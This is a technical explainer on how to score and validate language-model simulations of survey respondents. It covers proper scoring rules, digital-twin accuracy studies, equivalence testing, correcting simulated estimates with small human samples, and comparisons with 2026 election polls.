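Some products need to predict a particular person correctly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions twins that might negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. Such a twin is useless if it is right about people in general but wrong about its owner. A shop that recommends one product to each customer also needs to be right about the individual, as does a campaign that can send each voter only one leaflet. For these uses, the mode predictor is the right simulator and agreement is a sensible score.

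The best way to fill in a missing answer depends on how it will be used. A doctor whose records don't say whether a patient smokes wants the most likely answer for that patient, while a statistician counting smokers needs random draws, as in multiple imputation.

Other uses don't involve any particular person, so individual agreement isn't a relevant test. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator built without interviews or individual training records and scored on distributions. On new questions from survey series in its training data, its average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model that used demographics and 0.056 for repeating the national figure.

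Even so, individual records are worth keeping when the aim is purely statistical. A researcher can use them to test whether a simulator's probabilities are right by scoring those probabilities instead of its guesses.

### Scores that reward correct probabilities

A scoring rule compares a probability forecast with what happened. The rule is proper if the average score is best when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so that a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

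The **Brier score** for one person is

Brier = Σ (q(k) − y(k))²

where q(k) is the probability the simulator gave to answer k, and y(k) is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. Suppose the perfect simulator gives someone in group A an 80% chance of saying yes. If the person does say yes, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and if they say no, it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower scores are better. Some researchers count only one of the two options on a yes/no question, which halves every figure.

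**Log loss** is −ln q(k), where k is the answer the person gave and q(k) is the probability the simulator assigned to it. It is zero if the simulator was certain of that answer and infinite if the simulator assigned it zero probability.

These are the averages for the 1,000 people:

| | Agreement | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | 60% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| The same at a temperature of 0.5 | 65% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
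| Marginal copier | 52% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Mode predictor | 70% | 0.60 | infinite |

The mode predictor ranks first on agreement but last on both proper scores. Lowering the temperature improves agreement and worsens both proper scores.

A little algebra explains the difference. Among people with the same profile, where a share p(k) gives answer k, the expected Brier score is

Σ (q(k) − p(k))² + (1 − Σ p(k)²)

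The first part is the squared distance between the simulator's probabilities and the true ones, so it is zero only when they are equal. The second part depends only on the people. Expected agreement, Σ p(k) × q(k), has no penalty for differing from the true probabilities, so it keeps rising as the simulator moves probability to the most common answer.

The 0.40 is therefore the best possible score for anyone who knows only the group. To judge it, researchers often compare it with the score of a simple reference forecast:

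Brier skill score = 1 − (simulator's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

With the marginal copier as the reference, the perfect simulator's skill score is 1 − 0.40/0.48, or about 0.17, and the mode predictor's is −0.25. The 0.17 is again Goodman and Kruskal's tau, so it is a perfect score in the running example.

A forecast can have a poor Brier score for two reasons. It may be badly calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives an 80% chance do not occur 80% of the time. Or it may have low resolution, meaning that it gives nearly the same probabilities to people whose answers differ. The marginal copier is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of saying yes do say yes, but its resolution is zero. The mode predictor separates the groups but is badly calibrated.

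Proper scores can also test whether a simulator captures how a person's answers are related, if the researcher scores the combination instead of each answer. For the questions about spending on schools and hospitals, a simulator with the right probability for each pair of answers in each group has an average log loss of 1.05 per person. The perfect simulator asked one question at a time would have the best possible score on either question alone, but its average loss on the pair is 1.17 because it treats the two answers as unrelated within a group.

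These scores measure only the probabilities the researcher enters. Meister and colleagues found that many models state more accurate probabilities than the ones they sample from, so a good score for stated percentages doesn't show that the same model will produce an accurate survey when it fills in one answer at a time.

### When a model gives only answers

A researcher can score drawn answers by asking the simulator for each person's answer several times and treating the share of each answer as its probability. With few draws, this method penalizes a good simulator. The perfect simulator's average Brier score with m draws per person is 0.40 + 0.40/m. With one draw it scores 0.80, which is worse than the mode predictor's 0.60, so the mode predictor ranks higher, as it does on agreement. The perfect simulator's score improves to 0.48 with five draws and 0.41 with 40.

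There is a cheaper way that needs only two draws per person. Multiplying out the square in the Brier score gives

Brier = 1 + (chance that two draws match each other) − 2 × (chance that a draw matches the person)

Pairs of draws give direct estimates of both chances. The formula gives 0.40 for the perfect simulator (1 + 0.60 − 1.20) and 0.60 for the mode predictor (1 + 1 − 1.40). A simulator scores better (lower) when it agrees with people and worse (higher) when its own draws agree with each other.

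On a yes/no question, the formula simplifies further, and each person counts 2 if both draws were wrong and 0 otherwise. Both draws are wrong for 20% of people with the perfect simulator, 24% with the marginal copier and 30% with the mode predictor. With 1,000 people, the perfect simulator's score would typically land within about 0.025 of 0.40, which is easily precise enough to distinguish it from the mode predictor but only just enough to distinguish it from the marginal copier. More draws reduce the noise, but two are enough to get the right value on average.

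Log loss is a poor choice here. With 20 draws for each person, about one of the 100 people in group A who said no would never get a simulated no, and a single such person makes the average infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, but the result then depends on that amount.

### Language models against a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* applies proper scores to real models. It uses 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. It tests two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models. The models received a demographic profile and either picked one answer or gave a probability for each option.

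The important comparison is with methods that use no language model. The simplest is a lookup table, which records how people with each profile answered in one half of the real respondents and uses those answers to predict the other half. If too few people share a profile, the table uses a broader group. The researchers also trained two ordinary statistical models on the same facts.

On the American questions, the lookup table got 58.9% of answers right and the better statistical model 62.2%. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with the lookup table. On the World Values Survey, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the table's 38.8%.

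The accuracy comparison is a little unfair, because the lookup table always gives the most common answer, while a simulator that draws its answers should score lower. But the Claude models hardly varied. On the American questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in only 1.1% of cases when it ran twice on the same prompt. Merely reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% of them. The Brier scores remove the unfairness altogether, and the models still come out behind:

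| Brier score | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every option | about 0.61 | about 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Lookup table | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The first row follows from the number of options in each question. It shows that the two results differ considerably, though the researchers describe both as failures. The larger models achieved about four-fifths of the lookup table's improvement over equal chances on American attitudes, but only about a third on values across countries. A company without human data on its question can't build a lookup table, and a language model seems to be a fair substitute for one on American opinion.

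The same models did much better on totals. When they gave probabilities, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and real totals was 0.011 to 0.023 on the American questions, and about 0.04 on the international ones for the two larger models. When they picked single answers, the corresponding figures were 0.056 to 0.090 and 0.23 to 0.38.

The benchmark also includes a use that needs accurate results for groups rather than for individuals. A marketing team wants to know which segment of the population is keenest on something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong segment in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones, and it typically made the gap between the highest and lowest segments more than twice its true size.

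Part of that comes from sample size. The human shares came from the full surveys, but each question had only about 100 simulated people, so seven political categories would have about 14 each. With groups that small, even a perfect simulator would show a gap of 25 points or more between the highest and lowest category when the real gap was zero. Sample size can't explain the largest errors. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in the simulated answers.

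### What "85% accurate" means

The most quoted figure for individual accuracy, 85%, comes from a Stanford study in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then answered survey questions as each of them. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is therefore a ratio, not the share of answers the agents got right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, makes the same point and gives about 70% for agents that had only demographic facts.

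The latest version of the study, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Claude Opus 5.5. It covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Dividing each accuracy by people's own consistency gives the last column:

| | Answers matched | Divided by people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
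| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 75% on the scale that produced the famous 85%, so zero isn't a realistic starting point. The ceiling isn't 100% either. If both of a person's answers are drawn from the same odds, a program that knew those odds for everyone and always picked the most likely answer would match between 79.5% and 89% (the square root of 0.795) of answers.

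The proper scores are more informative. For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues asked the model for a probability for every option and computed Brier skill scores relative to the sample's own distribution of answers. The skill score was 0.03 with demographic facts, 0.21 with the interview and 0.28 with both the interview and the survey answers. All three sets of probabilities were well calibrated. On these questions, demographic facts therefore barely helped the model tell these people apart, while a two-hour interview helped a good deal.

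Some of the gain from interviews is closer to looking up answers than to predicting them. The transcripts contained an explicit answer to about 10% of each person's questions, and an explicit or implied answer to 41%. Those questions were mostly about facts of people's lives. The transcripts contained an explicit answer to only 2% of questions about political attitudes and votes.

An older analysis in the same paper, which used GPT-4o, is a good test of the two-draw formula. The interview agents matched about 66% of people's answers with GPT-4o and 69.4% with Claude Opus 5.5. When asked twice, GPT-4o gave the same answer 79% of the time and Claude 96%, while people repeated their own answers about 80% of the time. From these numbers, the formula gives a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for Claude. The repeat runs covered slightly different people and questions,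 so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. GPT-4o therefore looks like the better source of drawn answers, even though it is less accurate. This fits the spread of the answers, which was 93% of the human standard deviation with GPT-4o and 84% with Claude.

A model can also score well on accuracy without distinguishing between people. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. None of the prompted agents predicted the choices better than the sample average did. The models with the lowest error were fine-tuned on other participants' choices, and they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

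On the survey questions, however, better information about individuals made the sample more realistic too. Using interview and survey answers instead of demographic facts alone raised the spread from 70% to 87% of the human figure and roughly halved the distance between simulated and human distributions. The average correlation between pairs of answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the humans. Increasing agreement by adding information about people tends to improve the population results, but increasing it by sharpening the probabilities makes them worse. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these two sources of agreement, but a Brier score computed on the drawn answers does.

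### Twins on unfamiliar questions

The General Social Survey is decades old, and its questions are close to the subjects of the interviews. Peng, Gui and their colleagues ran a harder test. They took a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions and gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to make a twin of that person. Then 1,784 of the panelists and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods and measured 164 outcomes.

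| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own default) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, as a share of the scale. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers get. Adding the 500 answers to demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002.

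The full information improved the correlation more than the accuracy, and Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full information might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the second pair of twins is in the right order.

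A correlation of about 0.2 could be good or bad, depending on where the randomness comes from. If the twins drew their answers at random from the correct distributions given the 500 answers, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that those answers explain 20% of the variance, which would be quite good. Removing the random draw would then raise the correlation to about 0.44. When Peng and colleagues ran the twins at a temperature of 0, the correlation rose only to 0.232. Random drawing therefore doesn't explain the low correlation, and the twins' answers account for only about 5% of the variation between people.

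People's own inconsistency doesn't explain it either. On the General Social Survey's ordered questions, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between people's answers two weeks apart. If answers in the new studies were as stable, a program that predicted each person's typical answer exactly could reach a correlation of about 0.87 with the answers they gave.

Some of the other evidence against the twins is less convincing. Peng and colleagues found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts than to the real people's answers. They took this as a sign of stereotyping, but an ideal predictor would often show the same pattern. If the extra information explains less than half of the variation that demographics leave unexplained, the best predictions will, on average, be closer to the demographic predictions than to the real answers.

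The twins were also inaccurate at the population level. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their averages differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes a twin average about as precise as the average of ten real people.

Park and colleagues' results differ partly because they calculated correlation differently. They correlated each person's five personality scores with the simulated scores for that person, which gave 0.73 for agents with only demographic facts. Yet predicting the sample average for everyone gave the same average error as these agents. Most people's scores probably follow a similar order, so a generic profile correlates well with anybody's. Peng and colleagues correlated across people for each question, which is the relevant measure for predicting who would buy a product or vote for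 a candidate.

### Three scores for one survey

Some researchers report several scores because a single score can't show whether a simulator is good. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four tasks and scored each on individual accuracy and on how far its distribution of answers was from the population's. Adding facts to a simulated person's profile improved individual accuracy, with diminishing returns, but sometimes moved the overall distribution further from the real one. About half the useful information came from the best fifth of the facts.

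Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, simulated Europeans over 50 with two kinds of agent, one given seven demographic facts and the other about 175 of the person's own survey answers. The demographic agents clustered around the average and gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers on financial knowledge. When the researchers tried to repeat an American study of retirement saving, only the agents given a person's own answers reproduced its finding that knowledge, attitude to risk and thinking about the future strengthen or weaken one another's effects. The individual records helped as input to the simulation, but the test was of a relationship across the whole sample.

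Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, give the clearest comparison. They used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated 36 claims about COVID-19, half true and half false. Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The researchers treated 74 people as a pilot sample, which some of the methods could learn from, and simulated the other 1,392. They then asked three questions: whether traits such as education and open-mindedness had the right relationships with the score, whether the scores had the right distribution, and whether each simulated person resembled the real one. These are the results for four of their six methods:

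| Method | Relationships (1 is perfect) | Distance between distributions | Correlation with the person | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, all claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Profile only, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Five pilot respondents shown as examples, all claims in one prompt | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Small model fine-tuned on the pilot, with an added layer that picks the answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

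Of the six methods, showing examples ranked second on distribution and last on relationships. Judging by distribution alone would have favored it over asking about one claim at a time, which did much better on relationships and on individuals. Choi and colleagues also tried rectification, which uses the pilot's answers to correct the simulated averages. It produces no simulated individuals, so it can't have an individual score.

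The fine-tuned model was best on every measure except the average miss. That exception is expected, because its scores had nearly the right distribution, and a simulator that reproduces the real spread of scores often has a larger average miss than one that keeps its guesses near the middle. The model's correlation of 0.37 shouldn't be read as progress over the twins' 0.2, because each score averages up to 36 ratings, which cancels much of the randomness in single answers.

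## How much human data does validation need?

A validation study compares a simulator with a sample of people, and another sample from the same population would have answered a little differently. If 60% of a population would say yes and a pollster asks 500 people chosen at random, the standard error of the result is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. About 95% of such samples give a result within 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true figure. Halving that margin requires four times as many people.

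Sampling noise also inflates distances. A plain difference between two percentages can be positive or negative, so its noise averages out over many questions. A distance can't go below zero, so noise pushes it up on average, and adding more questions doesn't bring it back down. The last column here is for a five-point question on which people split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%:

| People in each sample | Margin of error for a 60% share | Average total variation distance between two human samples |
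|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 0.107 |
| 500 | 4.3 points | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 0.034 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 0.024 |

That column shows the noise floor, which is the score a perfect simulator would get from sampling error alone. With 100 respondents and one simulated answer for each, it is about 0.107. With a huge sample, a simulator that put a tenth of the population on the wrong option could get nearly the same score.

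The distance between simulated and human answers is hard to interpret without a floor, which is the same distance measured between two human samples. A second survey that asked the same question can supply the comparison. Otherwise, the researcher can split the respondents into random halves and average the distance between the halves over a few hundred splits. The sample sizes have to match. Splitting 1,000 respondents gives the floor for samples of 500, which is too lenient for a comparison that uses all 1,000. A simulator that outputs percentages instead of drawing individual answers adds no sampling noise, so a perfect one would average 0.034 against 500 people, below the floor for two human samples.

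Comparing two halves of one survey captures only random sampling error, because both halves were asked questions with the same wording and both lack the people who refused to take part. A second survey by a different pollster would reveal more of the error in human surveys.

### Deciding in advance how much error is tolerable

Suppose 60% of 50 human respondents say yes and a simulator predicts 70%. The difference is not significant on a standard test, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With 500 respondents, the same gap would be highly significant. A non-significant difference shouldn't count as a pass, because it may only mean that the researcher asked too few people.

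Equivalence testing requires evidence that the simulator's error is acceptably small. Before collecting data, the researcher sets the largest error acceptable for the intended use, say 5 points. The simulator passes only if the data rule out a larger error in either direction. To check this, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the simulated and human results and confirms that all of it lies between −5 and +5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

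If a simulator predicts that 62% of people will say yes and 60% of 500 people do, the interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference because the interval includes zero, but the simulator fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past the 5-point margin. With the same result from 1,000 people, the interval would be about −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the simulator would pass. More human data makes it easier for a good simulator to pass an equivalence test, but it also makes any imperfect simulator more likely to fail an ordinary test.

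If 60% of people would truly answer yes to a question, a perfect simulator needs about 820 human respondents for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 5 points. The number falls to about 205 with a tolerance of 10 points and rises to about 2,300 with a tolerance of 3 points. A simulator with a small error needs more respondents.

How much error to tolerate should depend on the decision at stake. A company choosing between a product that 70% of people like and one that 40% like can tolerate 10 points of error, but even 3 points is too much for a campaign in a close race.

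Someone with 820 human answers to a question already knows the yes share to within about 3.4 percentage points and doesn't need a simulator to estimate it. Validation is therefore useful only if its result carries over to questions that people haven't been asked.

### What a good match elsewhere can support

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish heuristic validation from statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model and people agree on some questions, then uses the model alone on related ones. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects some human answers in every study and uses them to correct the model's. Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation good enough for exploratory work, such as finding flaws in a questionnaire or choosing which ideas to test on people. A confirmatory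 claim, such as that a message changes people's minds, needs calibration.

Hullman and colleagues base their argument on a result by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues about when a model's answers can replace human ones without correction. The model must not have seen the test questions in training, and its errors must not shift the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. In one experiment that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To show that the errors are harmless for a new question, a researcher would already need to know how people answer it.

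Using models to explore ideas may produce many false positives. In a replication of 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a model with both rates screened 100 ideas, of which 10 really work, it would approve about 8 of the 10 and about 75 of the other 90. An approved idea would then be no more likely to work than one picked at random. This is close to a worst case, because the two rates may come from different models and a non-significant human result doesn't prove that there was no effect. Still, a researcher who screens ideas this way should first check how often the model finds no effect.

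A sounder way to generalise from a few questions to many is to list every question of interest in advance and pick at random which ones to put to people. If a company has 200 product ideas and surveys people about 40 of them, chosen at random, the simulator's average error on the 40 is a fair estimate of its average error on all 200. This holds even if the model memorised some of the answers, but the estimate doesn't apply to ideas that weren't on the list.

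### How many people a simulator is worth

The usual formula gives a million simulated answers a margin of error of a tenth of a percentage point, but adding more answers doesn't correct a simulator's bias. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) ask how many simulated answers a researcher should use for the confidence interval to contain the human figure at the intended rate.

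The method needs a set of earlier questions with human answers. For each possible k, the researcher takes k simulated answers to each question, builds a confidence interval from them, and checks whether it contains the human share. As k grows, the intervals narrow and miss the human share more often. For 95% intervals, the method picks the largest k for which the intervals miss on at most 2.5% of the questions, both at that k and at every smaller one.

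The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human share is itself an estimate. When an interval misses the true share, the human sample's share has about an even chance of falling on the other side of the truth from the interval, where the researcher will see the miss. Observed misses are therefore at least about half of the real ones, so limiting them to 2.5% limits real misses to about 5%.

For a new question, the researcher generates k answers and reports the interval they give. A poor simulator gets a small k and therefore a wide interval. The method guarantees coverage for any model, but the guarantee weakens when there are few earlier questions. In the yes/no case, coverage can fall short by up to √(2/m) with m earlier questions, so 200 questions guarantee only 85% coverage from a nominal 95% interval, though actual coverage may be higher. The guarantee is an average over questions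 and assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones.

For yes/no questions, Huang and colleagues show that k also measures the simulator's quality. They picture the model as drawing each answer at random from a fixed group of real people, so generating more answers reveals more about that group but nothing about anyone else. The simulator's typical error gives a rough estimate of the group's size. On a question with a 60% yes share, a sample of 96 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a sample of 24 has one of 10 points. A simulator that is typically off by 5 points is therefore worth about 96 people, and one that is off by 10 is worth about 24, however many answers it generates.

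### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Rectification uses human answers to the new question itself. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, set it out for surveys. The researcher averages the model's predictions over a large number N of profiles, then adds the average difference between human answer and prediction in a small sample of n real people:

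estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷ(i) + (1/n) Σ (y(j) − ŷ(j))

Here ŷ is the model's prediction for a profile and y is a real person's answer.

Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a 90% chance of saying yes and everyone in group B a 60% chance, when the true shares are 80% and 40%. Over 10,000 profiles, half from each group, the model's average prediction is 75%. The researcher then surveys 100 people, who happen to include 56 from group A and 44 from group B, and 62 of them say yes. The model's average prediction for those 100 people is 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 60% = 76.8%, which is 14.8 points too high. Subtracting that gap from the 75% average gives a corrected estimate of 60.2%.

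This estimate is closer to the true 60% than the human sample's 62%. The model's predictions were far too high, but they were higher for group A, so comparing them showed that the sample contained too many likely yes voters. Ordinary survey weighting would have fixed this problem too. Rectification is more useful when a profile contains too many facts for weighting to handle at once.

The human sample has to be a random draw from the population that the profiles describe, or the researcher has to weight it to match that population. If only enthusiasts agree to take part, the correction moves the estimate toward their views.

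### Why individual prediction matters again

The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

With thousands of profiles, the first term is close to zero. The second depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. An error that is the same for everyone adds nothing to the second term, because the correction removes it. An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of Var(y)/n, so the model helps only if its errors vary less than the answers themselves.

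Researchers can also multiply every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which Krsteski and colleagues choose from the human sample so as to minimise the variance. At 0 the estimate is just the human average, and at 1 it uses the predictions in full. In the running example, 100 human respondents and a very large set of profiles are worth this many respondents:

| What the model supplies for each profile | Predictions used in full | Predictions with the best weight |
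|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.8 or 0.4) | 120 | 120 |
| Overall share (0.6 for everyone) | 100 | 100 |
| Mode predictor's answer | 83 | 120 |
| One random draw from the true probabilities | 60 | 103 |

The perfect simulator's drawn answers rank last, although they would make the most realistic survey. In this calculation, the noise from each draw only makes the estimate less precise. So a researcher should use the simulator's averages to correct an estimate and its draws to create a realistic set of respondents. With the right weight, the mode predictor does as well as the probabilities, because there are only two groups and its answers separate them equally well.

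If the predictions are weighted optimally, a sample of n people gives as precise an estimate as n / (1 − R²) people would without predictions, where R² is the share of the variance in human answers that the predictions explain. Group membership explains 17%, so 100 people are equivalent to about 120. To double the effective sample size, the predictions would have to explain half the variance, and few survey profiles contain enough information to come close. Even then, the researcher would need equally rich profiles for the thousands of people who were not surveyed.

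Averaging several draws recovers most of the loss. In the running example, ten draws per profile would raise the 60 to 109. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that existing correction methods waste information by using one simulated answer per person when further answers cost almost nothing. In an artificial test, they trained a small network to predict a human answer from simulated ones. Using the average of eight draws instead of a single draw cut the squared error from 0.09 to 0.02. When the human answer also depended on how ambiguous the question was, the network did worse with the average (0.148) than with all eight draws (0.077), because the spread of the draws also carried information. Their method aims at accurate predictions and doesn't provide valid confidence intervals.

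### What 100 people bought

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on Americans' daily calorie intake, from a national health survey of about 8,500 people, and on two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small or older models and 100 human answers per question. These are averages over the three targets, with error as a percentage of the true value:

| How the model made its predictions | Error before correction | Error after correction | 100 people are worth |
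|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 4.3% | 104 |
| Profile plus a description based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 107 |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's earlier rounds | 34.7% | 2.8% | 102 |
| Fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 101 |

Most of the fall in error comes from the 100 people's answers. The best weights on the model predictions averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.30 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. At 0.05, the estimate is almost the same as the human average. When the researchers used the predictions in full, the 100 people gave only as much precision as 57 to 68 people would without predictions, which is about what the table of idealised simulators gives for a single random draw. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so randomness in their answers may be part of the reason.

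The largest gain, 14%, came from the calorie question with descriptions based on earlier answers, which means the predictions explained about 12% of the variance. Hullman and colleagues report a similar result from a study of moral dilemmas, where adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. They expect better models to help, but only up to a limit set by how unpredictable people are.

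Calorie intake shows that limit. Among white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 calories. Even the most accurate model was typically off by 815 calories per person, against an average intake of 1,766.

Rectification corrects one estimate and leaves the simulated answers unchanged. Krsteski and colleagues shifted every simulated answer by the overall correction and checked the error in seven subgroups. The error fell in six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. An accurate estimate for women needs a separate correction, based on a human sample with enough women.

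A team with 1,000 human answers also has to decide how to divide them between fine-tuning and correction, since it can't use the same answers for both. On the calorie data, the error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

### Old questions and new models

Rectification works even if a model has memorised old surveys, as long as it hasn't seen the human answers in the correction sample. Heuristic validation lacks this protection. Developers of the largest models usually publish only a cut-off date for their training data, so researchers can't check whether the data includes a particular question. The safest test uses questions that people answered after that date, or answers that nobody has published. Such tests are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions.

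A validation result also applies only to one model, one prompt and one period. Providers can change a model without changing its name, as Huang and Lee's reruns suggested. When a new model replaces an old one, questions that were new last year may be in its training data. A company that relies on simulated surveys therefore has to keep asking people new questions for as long as it uses the simulations.

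### The November 2026 midterms

An election is a good source of fresh answers because nobody can know the result in advance. In its test of 14 Senate races, Verasight, which sells human surveys, froze its forecasts five weeks before the vote. It extended its earlier national method to the states, with 1,000 profiles per state, and adjusted its model of the electorate to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol supplied the vote probabilities.

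| | Simulated polls | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did slightly better than the simulations on every measure. With each method's average lean removed, the race-to-race error was about 5.1 points for the polls and 6.0 for the simulations. The comparison covers only fourteen races, which mostly swung the same way, so the ranking could reverse in another election.

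An error of 8.3 points on a margin is about 4.15 points on a candidate's share. By the rough measure used earlier, that makes the simulation about as accurate as a random sample of 145 voters in each state. The polling averages are only as accurate as a sample of about 245. Pollsters interview far more people than that, so most of their error didn't come from sampling. Some of it may come from voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks.

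The simulated voters also differed too little from one another. When Verasight compared them with the CNN Voter Poll, most gaps between groups were in the right direction (a correlation of 0.79) but too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hardest to predict from a profile.

The accuracy of human polls varies between pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five organisations' final polls in up to six close Senate races. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. A simulator could therefore be more accurate than one reputable pollster and much less accurate than another. These figures aren't comparable with Verasight's, because they cover fewer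 races, use a different measure of error and come from polls taken closer to the vote.

Jonaitis and colleagues gave their simulated voters invented biographies, memories of major events and, for some, recent news, in addition to demographics. This moved the House forecast toward the Democrats, as the polls suggested it should, but much too far, to a margin of 18.7 points compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The benchmark was again imperfect, since polling averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points, according to Verasight, which was advertising its own polls. Still, this simulation was well to the left of the polls and the other was well to the right of the result, so no single correction would work for every simulated electorate.

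### Checks that need almost no human data

Researchers can rule out some simulators before paying for a survey. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two cheap checks and try them on nine models. The models answered as a man, a woman or an average person and rated, on a six-point scale, how much various claims could harm particular groups.

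One check tests whether the simulated ratings are logically consistent. If simulated men rate a claim 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the average person's rating has to be between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average for every claim on a topic. Most models failed both versions. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt kept the average in range for at least 80% of claims, and 19 of 96 were consistent with a single mix.

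Some of these failures may not be contradictions. If a model tends to rate a claim the same whether it answers as a man or as a woman, random variation alone will put its rating as an average person outside the other two up to two-thirds of the time. The looser version therefore penalizes models that give men and women similar opinions.

The other check compares the simulated gap between men and women with what any informed person would expect. Men and women should differ on how harmful claims about abortion are, but not on whether "A circle is round" is harmful. No model met both expectations. Three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a gender gap in harm ratings for plain facts, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 mini produced no clear gap on abortion.

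Neumann and colleagues also compared the simulated gaps with those in about 1,600 human ratings, but they treated differences that were not statistically significant as agreement, a mistake that equivalence testing avoids. One version of GPT-3.5 missed the human gender gap on abortion by 0.60 points, which counted as agreement because the difference was not significant, while its miss of 0.63 on claims about the United States was significant and counted as a failure.

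Both checks can reject a simulator, but neither can show that one is accurate. The earlier simulator that gave 55% yes in group A and 15% in group B had the right gap but the wrong level, yet it would pass both checks if it gave 35% for the average person.
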